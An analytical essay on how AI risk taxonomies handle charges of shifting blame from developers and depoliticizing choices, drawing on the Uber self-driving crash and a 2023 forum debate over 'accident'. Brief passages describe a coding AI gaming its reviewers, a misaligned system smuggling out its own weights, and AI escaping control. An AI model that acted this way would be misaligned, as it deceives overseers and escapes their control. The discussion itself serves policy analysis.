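# How Authors of AI Risk Taxonomies Answer Charges of Blame-Shifting and Depoliticization

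## The categories, the two charges and the three replies

An AI risk taxonomy sorts the ways artificial intelligence might cause harm into categories. Academics, companies, governments and campaign groups write them, mostly to help people decide which dangers to work on first and what to do about them. Some authors sort by the kind of damage, such as lost privacy, fraud, discrimination or unemployment. Others sort by what causes the harm, and their lists are called source-based taxonomies. If a terrorist group used a chatbot to help design a pathogen, the case would fall under weapons in a taxonomy sorted by damage. In a source-based taxonomy it would fall under misuse, alongside scam calls and faked videos of politicians, because a person intended the harm.

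Critics charge that source-based taxonomies shift blame away from the companies that build AI and that they present political choices as technical facts. People who write or use the categories can give three replies, each with some merit. Judging how much merit requires defining some terms.

### The categories

Most of that vocabulary comes from three taxonomies. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), from the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, divides its subject into malicious use, AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, uses misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, uses misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, plus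 "risk amplifiers" that make all of these worse.

Misuse, or malicious use, is harm that a person or group causes by deliberately using an AI system to do it, such as a hacker using a model to help attack a power company. Grey and Segerie count corporations and nation states among the possible culprits. Shah and colleagues add the condition that the use goes against the developer's intent. As worded, this excludes a developer's own harmful use of its system.

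Misalignment is harm from an AI system pursuing something its developer did not intend. Shah and colleagues imagine a coding system that is rewarded for the number of its changes that go live and learns to push mediocre code past its reviewers.

An accident is harm nobody intended. Shah and colleagues use a similar category, the mistake, in which the system does not know that its output will cause harm. For example, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. Writers disagree about whether the word "accident" also implies that nobody is at fault, and *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) objects to the phrase "unintended harms" when the malfunction was foreseeable.

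Organizational risk comes from failures inside the organizations that build or run AI, such as a weak safety culture. For example, a laboratory's managers might suppress an engineer's warning and release the model on schedule.

Structural risk comes from incentives and interactions among many actors, so changing one actor would not remove it. If five companies each cut testing because the other four do, persuading one to test properly may only cause it to lose customers.

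The three sets of labels line up roughly, though not exactly:

| Term | Hendrycks and colleagues | Shah and colleagues | Grey and Segerie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Malicious use | Misuse | Misuse |
| Misalignment | Rogue AIs | Misalignment | Misalignment |
| Accident | Part of organizational risks | Mistakes | Accidents, as a risk amplifier |
| Organizational risk | Organizational risks | No area of its own | Corporate indifference, as a risk amplifier |
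| Structural risk | AI race | Structural risks | Systemic risks; race dynamics, as a risk amplifier |

These authors all accept that their categories overlap. Shah and colleagues write that their areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive", and give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help smuggle out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Grey and Segerie expect most real risks to mix several causes.

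### The blame-shifting charge

In its simplest form, the blame-shifting charge is that the categories move responsibility from AI companies to users, machines or circumstances. Misuse is blamed on a user, misalignment on a machine, and accident on bad luck. Structural risk is blamed on everybody, which in practice can mean almost nobody. Only organizational risk is blamed squarely on the company, and two of the three taxonomies above have no main category for it.

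Grey and Segerie give critics good evidence for the charge of blame-shifting. They divide risks by "who or what bears primary responsibility" into three categories, which are humans using AI as a tool, AI systems behaving unexpectedly, and emergent effects of complex systems. The developer is not one of the three. They add that with systemic risks, responsibility becomes diffuse and traditional accountability frameworks become inadequate, which a company could cite in its own defense.

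The fullest statement of the worry that users get the blame is an essay in the online magazine Tech Policy Press, *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*. In it, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) describe several areas where the burden falls on individuals. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that the chatbot can make mistakes and that they should check important information, although the three writers consider confident error a feature of the technology. Makers of companion chatbots remind lonely teenagers that the companion is not a real person, when the companies could have kept teenagers out. Drawing on studies of the climate debate, they argue that stories about personal virtue and stories about systemic causes compete for limited space in public debate, and that the personal ones tend to win. They do not excuse users altogether, and they think lawyers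 who file invented citations deserve their penalties. Their target is company messaging and media coverage, so applying the argument to taxonomies requires the further assumption that a word like "misuse" affects readers the way a disclaimer does.

Workers can end up in the same position as users. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a medical chatbot that recommends a dangerous drug combination. The hospital has made a nurse the "human in the loop" who must check the chatbot's output, so the nurse is blamed for missing the error while the decision to install the chatbot goes unnoticed. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe made a related complaint in 2019, that discussions of misuse and accidents cover only the last causal step before the harm.

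Companies' own documents give the charge some support. For *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) collected 75 safety-related documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and examined how the wording sets up authority and obligation. They found that the companies spread responsibility across themselves, governments, civil society and users, and passed part of the safety burden to users through usage policies and reporting tools. The documents were vague about who would face consequences after a harm. This is an interpretive reading of three companies, and it cannot show how the documents affect readers. The study also found evidence against the charge. In one document, Google puts companies and developers on the front line against bad actors. But in the same document, Google urges governments to be cautious about liability for AI, because "the wrong frameworks might place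 unfair blame". A company can accept responsibility for preventing harm while resisting liability for it, and much of the dispute is about that difference.

### The depoliticization charge

The second charge, depoliticization, would stand even if every taxonomy readily blamed companies. The term comes from political science. *Rethinking Depoliticisation*, a post on the blog of the journal Policy & Politics, describes it as a narrowing of democratic politics that constrains people's choice over issues of public concern. Flinders and Buller's *Depoliticisation* (2006) focuses on politicians who move decisions to arm's length, partly to persuade the public that they can no longer be held responsible for them. The usual example is an independent central bank. Interest rates still help some people and hurt others, but a minister can now say that the experts set them.

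The same thing can happen without a minister. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, apply the idea to software, starting with a change that Google announced in 2019 to how extensions work in its Chrome browser. Google limited what any extension could do to web traffic, citing security and speed, but did not ban ad blockers. This settled, as a matter of browser design, the contestable questions of what people may block and who decides. The paper's history of spam filtering is more awkward for defenders of technical governance. Inboxes got much better while the organized capacity to challenge how filtering works collapsed, so good results do not refute a charge of depoliticization.

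The most sweeping version of this charge in AI safety comes from Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026). *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* describes several "decoys", topics that draw critics' attention while companies and investors gather money and power. The safety decoy treats safety as a matter of technical details and contexts of use and leaves out the concentration of power. The inevitability decoy presents the future of AI as already fixed, and talk of a race between great powers reinforces it. Once people accept that picture, Vertesi and colleagues write, "risky business decisions are reconstituted as necessary".

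Both papers address something broader than risk taxonomies, but their criticism can be applied to individual categories. "Misalignment" replaces the question of what a powerful system should do, and for whom, with the question of whether it does what its developer intended. "AI race" describes companies as competitors under pressure and leaves out whether they should be racing at all and who profits from it. "Misuse" makes the developer's permitted uses the standard from which users depart. In each case, the critic says, the category presents someone's choice, which citizens could have debated, as a technical problem or a fact of life.

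Vertesi and colleagues argue from sociological theory and examples, and their argument is hard to test. They also list a regulatory decoy, so an author who recommends regulation can still face the charge. A charge deserves some suspicion when so many possible answers to it count as further evidence for it. The narrower charge, that a particular category hides a particular choice, is easier to check because a reader can look for that choice.

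### The three replies

The first reply is that the categories are analytical and sort causes and remedies without attributing blame. Shah and colleagues say they group risks by what drives differences in mitigation. A developer can restrict access and watch for suspicious requests to counter a malicious user, but needs better training and oversight to counter a misaligned system. Grey and Segerie likewise say that they sort by cause "to understand intervention points". However, their phrase about "primary responsibility" comes in the next sentence. They may have meant responsibility in a causal sense, though the reply works only if readers can tell.

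The second reply is that safeguards against misuse, and alignment itself, are explicitly the developer's job. Hendrycks and colleagues call for legal liability in their chapter on malicious use, where someone trying to shift blame would be unlikely to put it. They reason that developers have more control over general-purpose systems than anyone downstream. One rule they suggest is strict liability, which requires companies to pay for harm they cause even if nobody proves they were careless, and so would make them cut risks and buy insurance. Shah and colleagues do not go that far, but their whole chapter on misuse describes measures for a developer to take.

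*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) bears on this second reply. It reports a Delphi study of 24 AI risks with 272 experts, who gave ratings anonymously, read one another's reasons and then rated again. On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts typically gave developers of general-purpose AI a 4 or 5 for responsibility across nearly all the risks, including malicious use. Governments and regulators scored about as high. Members of the public affected by AI, whom the experts rated among the most vulnerable, typically got a 2 or 3. So people can think in terms of misuse and still hold developers highly responsible. But the experts are a self-aware and well-informed group, and their ratings are weak evidence of how newspaper readers or juries would assign responsibility.

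The third reply is that the organizational and race categories already cover corporate conduct. Hendrycks and colleagues describe firms that put profit before safety and suppress internal concerns, and they cite the Ford Pinto, a car that Ford rushed to market with a fuel tank liable to explode in rear collisions. Grey and Segerie include "corporate indifference", meaning that companies accept known risks when profits are at stake. This reply answers the charge that the literature leaves out companies, but it is weaker against critics who object to where the taxonomies put corporate conduct, because Grey and Segerie treat indifference as something that amplifies the main risks and not as one of them.

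Most of these passages were not written as replies to critics. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, published their introduction to catastrophic risk for a wide audience in 2023, before the critics' papers of 2025 and 2026. Taxonomy authors and their critics have rarely responded to each other directly. The clearest case is an online argument among AI safety researchers in 2023 over the words "accident" and "misuse". A paragraph on liability that was not written as a reply shows that a taxonomy has room for corporate responsibility, but not that its authors considered whether their category names shift blame away from companies.

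### Three senses of "responsible"

Much of the dispute arises because "responsible" has several meanings. Someone responsible for a harm may have caused it, had a duty to prevent it, or deserve blame for it, and often only some of these are true. A driver who hits a child who has run out from behind a van may have caused the injury without deserving blame. A lifeguard who sleeps through a drowning did not cause it in the ordinary sense, but had a duty to prevent it and deserves a lot of blame.

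Researchers who measure or discuss responsibility define it differently. Saeri and colleagues define it by capability (who can address a risk), obligation (who should) and causal influence (whose conduct contributes to the harm), but collect a single rating for all three. Readers therefore can't tell from a 5 for developers why they scored so high or whether they deserve blame when something goes wrong. De and colleagues separate forward-looking responsibility, a shared duty to prevent harm, from accountability, the obligation to explain and justify harm that has happened. They complain that companies talk fluently about forward-looking responsibility.

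In an invented case, a company's chatbot has a filter that refuses to write phishing emails, messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money. Customers complain that the filter also blocks harmless marketing copy, and a rival's chatbot refuses less. In March the company loosens the filter. In May a user has the chatbot write five thousand emails in the name of a bank, and forty people lose their savings.

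The user caused the losses. The company also caused them if the old filter would have stopped the emails, and the rival's laxer product played some part. None of these causes cancels the others. The user had a duty not to defraud anyone, and the company plausibly had a duty to keep a reasonable filter in place and to test the new one before release. How much blame the company deserves depends on facts not yet given. It deserves a good deal if its engineers warned in March that fraud would follow, but may deserve little if they tested the new filter carefully and the user found an ingenious way around it. The user deserves blame either way, and blaming the company fully would not reduce the user's share, because blame need not add up to a hundred percent.

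All three taxonomies classify the May emails as misuse. A defender can give the first reply, that the label identifies a cause and a remedy, and the second, that the remedy (a better filter) is the company's job. A critic can answer that the headline will still read "criminal misuses chatbot" and leave out what happened in March. The defender can then give the third reply and point to the organizational and race categories, which cover a decision to loosen safeguards under competitive pressure. But the company can excuse that decision by saying its rival did it first. Shah and colleagues describe structural risks as harms where "no single agent is at fault", and a company could borrow that phrase even though a particular manager approved the change.

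The depoliticization charge, by contrast, concerns who decided how many frauds to accept in exchange for fewer annoying refusals. The company decided this in March by adjusting a threshold, and nobody outside it had a say.

### Four questions for every case

The replies are easier to test against particular documents and events than in general, mainly by asking four questions. These are similar to the ones in an earlier essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, which examines what AI risk frameworks seek to protect, whom they task with managing risks, by what methods, and where they intervene.

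1. What do the authors say the categories are for? The first reply depends on this. An author who announces a sorting of remedies and then assigns fault has weakened it.
2. Whom do they tell to act? The second reply predicts that developers will come up often, even under misuse. "Society" or "stakeholders" is a poor answer, since nobody can check whether society did its part.
3. Does anything bind those people? A recommendation that companies monitor for fraud costs a company nothing to ignore, whereas a statute or a liability rule does not depend on goodwill. The phishing company could have endorsed every recommendation in the literature and still loosened its filter.
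4. What do the authors leave out of scope? Shah and colleagues set structural risks aside, on the ground that these often need new norms or institutions and are much harder for a developer to address. That is a fair reason for a technical paper to be narrow. It also means that the area where they expect to need a "broader political discussion" is one for which they propose no approach of their own.

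## The structural category of 2019 and the Uber crash

The idea of structural risk from AI began as an attempt to correct something very like blame-shifting. By early 2019 most discussions sorted AI's dangers into misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an article for the law and security site Lawfare, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both labels direct attention to "the last step in a causal chain", either a person who misused a system or a system that behaved in a way nobody intended. Governments then aim their remedies at that step. They write ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrict obviously dangerous technology and punish culpable individuals, and they miss earlier chances to intervene.

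The article was not a reply to critics. It comes closer to an early version of their complaint.

### Beyond the last step

Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding a structural perspective, which they explained by asking what would have to change to prevent a harm. Someone who thinks in terms of misuse wants to change a malicious person's motives or access, while someone who thinks in terms of accidents wants a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. Both assume that one agent could greatly reduce the danger by behaving differently. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations this would leave the risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared this to an avalanche, where it may help more to ask why the slope became so steep than to ask what set off the slide.

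They use "structure" to mean the circumstances in which people make decisions, such as who competes with whom and what each side knows about the other. Their historical example is the First World War. On one reading, European railways helped turn a crisis into a general war without malfunctioning or being misused, because their timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all.

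Structure and AI can affect each other. AI can change structure, for instance by helping one state track another's missile submarines. The second state, fearing it could no longer retaliate after a first strike, might then escalate early in a crisis, and a nuclear war could follow without any AI system taking part. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also list monopolies, lost jobs and eroded privacy as possible effects of this kind.

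Existing circumstances can also make AI more dangerous. They quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought America would build autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage in speed. Their main example is the Uber crash.

### What happened in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

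Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that commentators first blamed the car's unreliable vision, but the car had detected Herzberg early enough to stop. It failed to stop because engineers had turned off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an overly sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

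The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its final account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), nine months after the article. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, had earlier reported the investigators' preliminary finding that the car did not slow down because its built-in emergency braking was off. That explanation was incomplete, because the car had two systems that could brake in an emergency and Uber had limited both.

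Volvo had built the car with automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's driving system took control. Uber and Volvo gave investigators two technical reasons: the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misread signals, and the car had no way to choose between conflicting braking commands.

Uber's own system could also brake, but after detecting an emergency it delayed braking for one second in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. It would then brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at various moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, and it discarded the record of her movement each time the classification changed. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and began the one-second delay, and the car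 hit her at 39 miles per hour.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe were too quick to dismiss the vision system, which did fail, but they were right that the brakes mattered. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with the car's own automatic braking left on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, restaged the crash with a dummy and found that the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal.

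The investigators wrote nothing about the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. That part of the story comes from a 2018 Business Insider report based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. The employees described senior managers anxious to give Khosrowshahi a pleasant demonstration ride. Business Insider reported that the wish to impress him motivated the decision "in part", a qualification that Zwetsloot and Dafoe left out.

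Uber and Volvo had reason to prefer a technical explanation, and disgruntled employees may have preferred a scandalous one. The accounts could both be true, since the radars could have conflicted while managers decided how much effort to spend on fixing the problem. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency, agreed with Volvo on which braking command would take priority, and resumed testing in December 2018 with Volvo's automatic braking enabled. Uber could presumably have made the radar and braking changes before the crash.

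Uber's staffing is better evidence that it traded safety for progress. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which Uber said let it run more cars. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban, retraining nine and firing nine, but supervisors rarely looked at the cabin video. Its self-driving unit had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. Corbett (2018), in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*, reported that a manager emailed safety warnings to executives days before Herzberg's death.

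Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. She had completed the route 73 times, and the investigators also called her inattention a typical effect of "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop watching a machine that nearly always works.

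Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (Billeaud and Snow, 2023, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, Associated Press). Prosecutors did not charge Uber. Khosrowshahi had admitted to employees several times that the company was partly at fault, according to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*.

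This outcome fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's complaint, since the criminal penalty fell on the last person in the chain. It also bears on the reply that classifying causes does not assign blame. The NTSB separates the two far more strictly than any taxonomy author can, because its rules say that it does not assign fault and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. Even so, the person it named under "probable cause" was the one convicted. Nothing indicates that prosecutors followed the NTSB, and video of the driver looking away from the road made the case easy to prosecute anyway.

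### Does the crash fit the category?

The crash is an odd example of a structural risk by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own test, under which changing one agent's behavior should leave the risk about the same. Herzberg might well have lived if one company, Uber, had left Volvo's automatic braking on, kept the second operator or watched its own cabin video. Uber later reran the crash in simulation with software from September 2018, and the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided her.

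A defender could say that the relevant agent is the engineer, and that another engineer with the same anxious bosses may make the same choice. That is plausible, but the structure is then inside Uber, and identifiable managers created it. Most people would call that an organizational failure and hold the company responsible.

A defender could also argue that if Uber had been careful, a careless rival might have killed someone a year later. The NTSB's findings give this argument some support. Arizona still let other developers test in the way Uber had, and 21 states had no rules on such testing in June 2019. Only 16 companies had filed the safety reports that the federal regulator invited, while 62 held testing permits in California alone. These findings show that rivals were free to be careless, but they are not evidence that any of them were.

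Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that career and market pressures heightened the risk of the crash. On the most charitable reading, they did not mean that the crash was entirely structural. Calling a harm "structural" can mean that incentives contributed to it, or that no single actor could have prevented it. The crash supports only the first meaning, which applies to most corporate disasters and excuses nobody. The second would be an excuse if it were true. Blame shifts when someone proves that incentives contributed and the audience concludes that nobody could have acted differently.

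The article makes that mistake easy because it defines the perspective in the strong sense but illustrates it with a case that fits the modest one. Google DeepMind's 2025 definition, in a paper Dafoe also co-wrote, leans toward the strong sense.

### Who made the slope steep?

Explaining the crash by incentives rather than the operator's conduct helps answer the charge of blame-shifting but invites that of depoliticization. Unlike snow on a mountainside, the pressures around Uber's test cars came from people with motives, including an elected governor. Uber's chief executive was reportedly weighing whether to close the unit. Arizona's governor had issued an order in 2015 that let companies test automated cars with almost no conditions, and another 17 days before the crash that set no special safety requirements for cars with a person inside. The federal regulator had decided to keep companies'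 safety reports voluntary.

After the crash, Pennsylvania published guidance that asked companies testing above 25 miles per hour to use two operators or give a single operator extra training. Arizona suspended Uber's testing but did not change the rules for other companies. The two states responded to the same death with different structures, so the structure was a political choice.

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) make the strongest recent statement of the depoliticization charge in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*. They criticize talk of catastrophic risk and do not discuss structural risk by name. They argue that debates about whether a future AI might escape human control displace questions about energy, labor, data and the concentration of power. In their view, social conflicts are then treated as problems of system design, decisions about infrastructure or working conditions become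 "matters of engineering rather than collective democratic choice", and industry insiders gain authority at the public's expense.

They also object to treating "AI" as a single thing that acts on its own, because this hides the people and companies who make the decisions. Their example is the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. They say that talk of "rogue" agents made OpenAI's security failures look like quirks of a machine.

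Luccioni and LaCroix partly agree with Zwetsloot and Dafoe. They complain that people interpret deep problems through their most visible symptoms, which is close to the complaint about the last step in a causal chain, and both pairs want to move attention back toward causes. They disagree about who or what causes the problems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that AI might displace workers by making it more attractive to replace labor with capital, or create monopolies by favoring big companies. In sentences like these, the technology is the actor and employers merely respond. A critic would prefer to hear that particular firms may replace their workers, and that a legislature could tax them for it or stop them.

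Zwetsloot and Dafoe, however, call safety "not just a technical challenge but also a political one". They say that technical improvements would not be enough, and that countries usually change structural pressures through legislatures, agencies and courts, which write regulations and specify who is legally liable. This is a good defense against the claim that structural thinking leaves no room for politics.

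The defense is weaker on the obstacles to such measures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say the biggest one tends to be regulators' lack of resources and competence. That is a rather technocratic diagnosis, and their own example does not support it very well. The NTSB judged that the federal regulator apparently did not intend to write safety standards for automated driving at the time. In a statement attached to the report, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg described a permissive regulator that wanted to advance the technology without "squelching innovation". The regulator may have lacked staff, but it also preferred to be permissive, and Arizona's governor had a similar preference. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend bringing social scientists and historians into AI policy, but they write much less about how the public might overrule such preferences.

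### Malice, incompetence and incentives

Clarke and Whittlestone's *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, answers the charge another way, by no longer treating "structural" as a category. It describes structure as a lens for examining any risk, including misuse and accidents. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. A better question is how much incentives matter in a given case, and how much changing them would help compared with other measures.

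Treating "structural" as a lens, not a category, removes one route to blame-shifting, because a company can no longer argue that its conduct belongs under "structural" and not under negligence. Examining Uber's incentives leaves every other judgment about Uber in place. But Clarke and Whittlestone also describe risks that arise mostly from structure, including stories in which competent and well-meaning people hand control to AI systems because that is "the only way to remain economically and militarily competitive". Anyone worried about depoliticization will object that "only way" leaves out who decided that staying competitive came first and who else had a say.

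They also cite the Uber crash, mistakenly calling the victim a passenger, and say it could be "well-described" as an accident because the engineers showed some incompetence. One commenter objected that the engineers must have realized the change would make the cars less safe. In the commenter's view, they had therefore chosen to put looking good ahead of safety, perhaps telling themselves that they had no choice because their livelihoods depended on it.

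A co-author replied to this reader, conceding that they would no longer write "well-described" and had come to find the whole abstraction mostly confusing. The co-author added that when something goes wrong, "it can be due to malintent, incompetence, or the incentives", and often to a mixture of all three.

This is clearer than "structural risk", and it adds incentives to personal failings without replacing them. But it still has the gap the reader complains about. Suppose a manager knows that cutting the crew to one will endanger pedestrians, wishes them no harm, understands the engineering well, and does it anyway to get more cars on the road. The manager is neither malicious nor incompetent, so the case goes under incentives, where it is easy to forget that the manager made a choice.

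Another comment in the thread fills this gap with a scale borrowed from law. It runs from intent, through side effects that someone knew would happen, to recklessness (knowing harm was possible), negligence (not knowing when one should have) and accident. On that scale, a company that had fired nine operators for using their phones, and then rarely checked on the rest, looks closer to recklessness than to accident. This is a reader's judgment, not a court's finding. Landsberg also said that the crash "was not an accident", because it was predictable.

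The legal scale also has a weakness. It grades states of mind, so it explains little about why so many people in the same position make the same bad choice. Preventing another crash requires understanding the incentives behind that choice, though deciding who should answer for the last one still requires knowing who understood the danger.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract?

Part of the depoliticization charge is the causal claim that talk of catastrophe pushes other questions aside. In the philosophical analysis *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) tested this claim by setting it out as premises and a conclusion, which they call the Distraction Argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk, which they define as the risk of human extinction, increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy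 debates while they promote self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second premise is that these effects distract from harms that AI is causing now.

For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than talk of existential risk does. Executives have long dominated debates about their own industries, and those in tobacco and energy usually did so by playing down risks. The researchers note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. They conclude that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported", but grant that some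 trade-offs between present and future risks may exist.

Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so Uuk has a stake in the answer. The argument is still reasonable, because critics who say that one topic crowds out another should show that attention to the second fell. Luccioni and LaCroix do not show this, and some of their own evidence suggests that the public kept paying attention to land and electricity while experts discussed extinction. They report that opposition to data centers became one of the most bipartisan issues in the 2026 US midterm elections, and that places from San Francisco to Thailand have paused construction.

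But distraction is only part of the charge, because a topic can get plenty of attention and still reach the public as a technical problem. Newsom's veto is an example. It suggests that talk of catastrophe was not steering California's laws, as Swoboda and colleagues say. But his stated reasons included the burden on the state's AI companies and the threat to innovation in a competitive global market, so he treated the race as a fact that lawmakers must adapt to.

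## The 2023 argument over "accident" and "misuse"

On January 30, 2023, the AI safety researcher David Krueger published *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* on LessWrong, an online forum used by many people in the field. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) Krueger (2023) asked colleagues to stop dividing AI's dangers into accidents and misuse. Several commenters defended the term "accident" in direct but brief and informal replies to the charge that it lets developers avoid blame.

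Krueger expects companies to deploy AI recklessly and negligently, without accounting for the harm to everyone else, and considers this the default for any technology with large side effects and no regulation. Krueger argues that calling a resulting catastrophe an "accident" absolves researchers and companies who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did. "Misuse" wrongly suggests that the developers had an evil purpose and that the technology achieved it, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Most people, Krueger writes, are just "somewhat selfish" and will accept some risk of extinction for a large personal benefit.

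The head of a laboratory might think there is a 5 percent chance that the next system will escape human control, and train it anyway because success would bring a fortune. "Misuse" sounds wrong because the laboratory head does not want the catastrophe, but "accident" seems a poor description of a gamble with known odds. Krueger calls most extinction risk "structural", like climate change, but argues that the incentives pushing developers toward recklessness do not excuse it.

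### Can someone be to blame for an accident?

Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, read the passage about absolving developers "over and over" and could not follow it, since people blame each other for accidents all the time. He gave the example of a driver who takes a dare to close their eyes for 20 seconds and accidentally drives through the front door of an IKEA. To Byrnes, "accident" means only that the people who switched on the system did not want what happened.

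Engineers often use "accident" without implying that nobody was at fault. John Wentworth, a safety researcher, associated the word with a "painfully obvious risk that was not actually mitigated", which is what industrial accidents tend to be. Another commenter, Erich Grunewald, pointed out that aviation losses are called accidents even though everyone knows that planes sometimes crash. The system safety literature, as *Unsafe at any AUC* summarizes it, groups accidents with losses and mishaps as undesired outcomes, and reserves "hazard" for the conditions that can lead to them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential research agenda, defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from machine learning systems, for instance when their designers specify the wrong objective.

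Seb Farquhar, another commenter, thought Wentworth had not really contradicted Krueger. He argued that if "accident" implies that nobody was negligent, and ignoring an obvious risk is negligent, then the disasters Krueger has in mind are not accidents. They fall between accident and misuse, and may account for most of the danger. Krueger told Byrnes more bluntly that "a known side-effect is not an accident."

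Olivier Coutu noted that road safety professionals have been dropping the word "accident." Coutu gave the example of a child who carelessly breaks a vase and says "it was an accident," meaning that the child did not do it on purpose, did not see it coming and should not be blamed. Byrnes thought the child was asking for much less blame than for smashing the vase deliberately, and perhaps none, depending on the circumstances. A parent who answers "you should have been more careful" accepts that it was an accident but still blames the child.

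Byrnes's best example was Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979. President Carter's commission on the disaster had "accident" in its title, and Byrnes said that it still assigned plenty of blame. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* supports this. Other investigators had named operator error as the fundamental cause. The commissioners agreed that the operators could have kept the event small by leaving the emergency cooling on, but thought this explained little. The operators had poor training and confusing procedures, and more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. Thirteen months earlier, a senior engineer at the company that supplied the reactor's steam system had warned that operators might make this very mistake, but no new instructions followed. The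 commissioners attributed the shortcomings to the utility, its suppliers and the federal regulator, and a speaker opening a hearing on the report in the U.S. Congress called it "a striking indictment of the institutions most involved".

The commissioners also wrote that, given these deficiencies, such an accident was "eventually inevitable". In the report this is an accusation, though it sounds like an excuse out of context. Byrnes was right that people can say "accident" and assign blame in the same document. But the commissioners had a whole report in which to explain who had failed, while a list of AI risks often explains each category in a single sentence.

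Coutu was not persuaded and would have preferred "incident". Coutu summed up the disagreement in two steps: "accident" means unintentional, and unintentional means less blame. Byrnes doubted the second step, or at least its strength. They disagreed partly because they were making different comparisons. Calling a disaster an accident clearly reduces blame compared with calling it sabotage, but what matters to a company choosing its words is whether it also reduces blame compared with "failure" or "incident".

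### What people hear

Some of this argument is about what ordinary people take "accident" to mean, which surveys can measure. *How members of the public interpret the word accident* (Girasek, 1999) reports a telephone survey of 943 American adults from the autumn of 1996. On hearing the word, 83 percent usually thought of something preventable, 71 percent of something unpredictable, 26 percent of something controlled by fate and 4 percent of something deliberate.

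These numbers partly support both sides. Krueger complained that "accident" makes a disaster sound like "an unpredictable effect", and most respondents did take the word to imply unpredictability. But they associated it most strongly with a lack of intent, which is the meaning Byrnes defended, and few associated it with fate. Girasek suggests that people can believe without contradiction that an accident was preventable but unpredictable, because nobody can tell in advance which family will have a house fire. That reasoning applies less well to an AI company that has just read its own safety team's warning.

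The survey is old, and 62 percent of the people contacted refused to take part. Its questions concerned falls, drownings, fires, poisonings and car crashes, not corporate disasters, and none of them asked about blame. Girasek (2023) later reviewed eleven studies from seven countries in *Does Scientific Evidence Support a Ban on Using the Word "Accident"?* Between 56 and 89 percent of respondents thought injuries were preventable despite hearing the word "accident", and in two studies that replaced "accident" with "injury" the answers did not change. She concluded that objections to the word rest more on conviction than on evidence. Girasek has been part of this controversy for decades, but the result still counts against the view that the word alone makes people fatalistic.

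Her earlier paper also gives a reason to be wary of more accusing words. Campaigners who insist that injuries are preventable may lead people to blame the injured, and she cites reports that others often regard the parents of drowned children as incompetent. Similarly, if the public heard that an AI disaster was "no accident", it might first blame the user or the employee at the keyboard, who may not be responsible.

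### Boeing and the word "structural"

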